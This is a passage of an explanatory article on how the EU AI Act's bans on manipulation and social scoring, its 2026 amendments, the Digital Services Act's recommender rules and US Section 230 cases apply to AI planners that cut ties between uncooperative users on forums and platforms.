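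The guidelines' example of a therapeutic chatbot gives little support to an operator whose planner has good aims. The chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and the Commission considers it unlikely to cause significant harm because the benefits to users' health outweigh their temporary discomfort. The people who bear that discomfort also get the benefit, but when a planner cuts a defector's ties, the defector bears the loss and other people gain.

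A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The European Commission does not count loneliness as such a situation, because anyone may experience it, but exploiting it may still fall under the manipulation ban. Lonely people may be especially willing to accept whatever ties a rewiring system offers.

Network bots are also subject to Article 50 of the Act. Since August 2026, it has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A commercial service that copied the 2020 experiment's hidden bots would break this rule. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so it would not cover the laboratory studies.

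### When rating cooperation becomes social scoring

The ban on social scoring is a more serious obstacle for a planner that rates people by their past cooperation and cuts their ties. It applies to private companies as well as governments. The guidelines set out three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics.
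3. The resulting score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment that is in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

The table applies these conditions to the forum and to the national platform, on the assumption that the platform also runs an online marketplace and uses records of disputes between buyers and sellers to decide whom to suggest as a friend.

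| Part of the test | Forum | National platform |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system in use | Yes, if the planner learned its rule | Yes, if the planner learned its rule |
| Rates social behaviour over time | Yes | Yes |
| Can lead to worse treatment | Yes, fewer ties | Yes, fewer ties and suggestions |
| Treatment in an unrelated context | No | Probably |
| Unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Probably not, if cuts are limited and members can appeal | Depends on the rule |
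| Likely result | Allowed | Banned |

The Act's definition of an AI system is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. The learned planner clearly counts as AI, but researchers wrote the encouragement planner's rule by hand. An operator might argue that the encouragement planner is not an AI system and so does not meet the first condition, even though it treats defectors in much the same way as the learned planner.

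A planner that keeps a record of each person easily meets the second condition. According to the European Commission, a score can be a number, a ranking or a label, so the label "defector" would be enough. The learned planner is harder to classify because it has no memory. Its operator could argue that it never evaluates anyone "over a certain period of time", but a court might answer that it classifies the same people again in every round.

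Losing ties is worse treatment in the ordinary sense. It is enough that the score could lead to such treatment, so the argument that neighbours make the cuts is a weak defence for a planner's operator. The guidelines also list exclusion from society among the outcomes the ban aims to prevent.

Whether the ban applies therefore depends mainly on where the data come from and how severe the treatment is. The forum uses records of help given there to arrange work there, so the contexts match. The guidelines state that scoring can encourage good behaviour and that the ban is not meant to affect lawful evaluation for a specific, legitimate purpose. The platform uses marketplace disputes to arrange friendships, which is much harder to defend and would be enough for the ban to apply even if each cut were small.

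Planners that keep no record of past behavior raise a problem of proportionality. The encouragement planner treats someone who first defects in round 15 the same as someone who has defected in all 15 rounds. This hardly matters in a game with small stakes, but on a platform someone could lose most of their contacts after one lapse. An operator could reduce the legal risk by having the planner track past behavior and respond mildly to a first defection, though keeping a longer record would also make the planner look more like a scoring system.

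Data protection law may also limit such planners. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a score could also raise questions under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A planner that only advises neighbours may fall outside the article, because people make the final choice.

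### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which left the bans on manipulation and social scoring unchanged. The regulation added two bans to Article 5, on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both new bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

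The amendments matter more for enforcement. Only the Commission's AI Office can now enforce the Act against providers of AI systems built into very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It can act on a complaint, inspect premises, and order a company to explain its system. If a company refuses to cooperate, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. National authorities would normally still be responsible for a planner on the forum or on the platform with 20 million users.

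The EU's AI Act treats AI systems that evaluate workers' behaviour, or allocate tasks based on it, as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. A planner that rearranged teams according to who cooperates would probably count as high-risk. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, but the bans in Article 5 already apply to workplaces.

### Rules for recommenders

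The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law from 2022, comes closer to meeting Lazar's demand for transparency. Under Article 27, online platforms must explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, including which criteria matter most and why. A platform whose friend suggestions depended on past cooperation would have to say so in plain language. Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, a ban that could cover a misleading button for accepting every suggestion at once.

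Very large platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour (Article 38). They must assess and reduce systemic risks too, including those from their recommenders.

These rules leave gaps in both cases above. The forum would probably be exempt from Article 27, which does not apply to small enterprises. The national platform would have to publish its main parameters, but with 20 million users it is too small for the duties on profiling and systemic risk. So it could rate every user's cooperation without offering a version that doesn't use ratings, as long as it complied with the bans in the AI Act.

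Even on a very large platform, the option without profiling may protect people less than it seems to. It gives users a choice about the suggestions they receive, but a low cooperation score might still lower their place in everyone else's suggestions. None of these articles requires a platform to let its users vote on the recommender.

In the United States, the legal argument has been more about whether platforms are liable for their recommendations at all. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), relatives of people killed or injured in attacks by Hamas argued that Facebook's algorithms helped connect the group's supporters, partly by suggesting friends. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims under Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. One judge dissented, arguing that suggesting friends is the platform's own act. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024),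 a different appeals court took a similar view of video recommendations and allowed a lawsuit to proceed.
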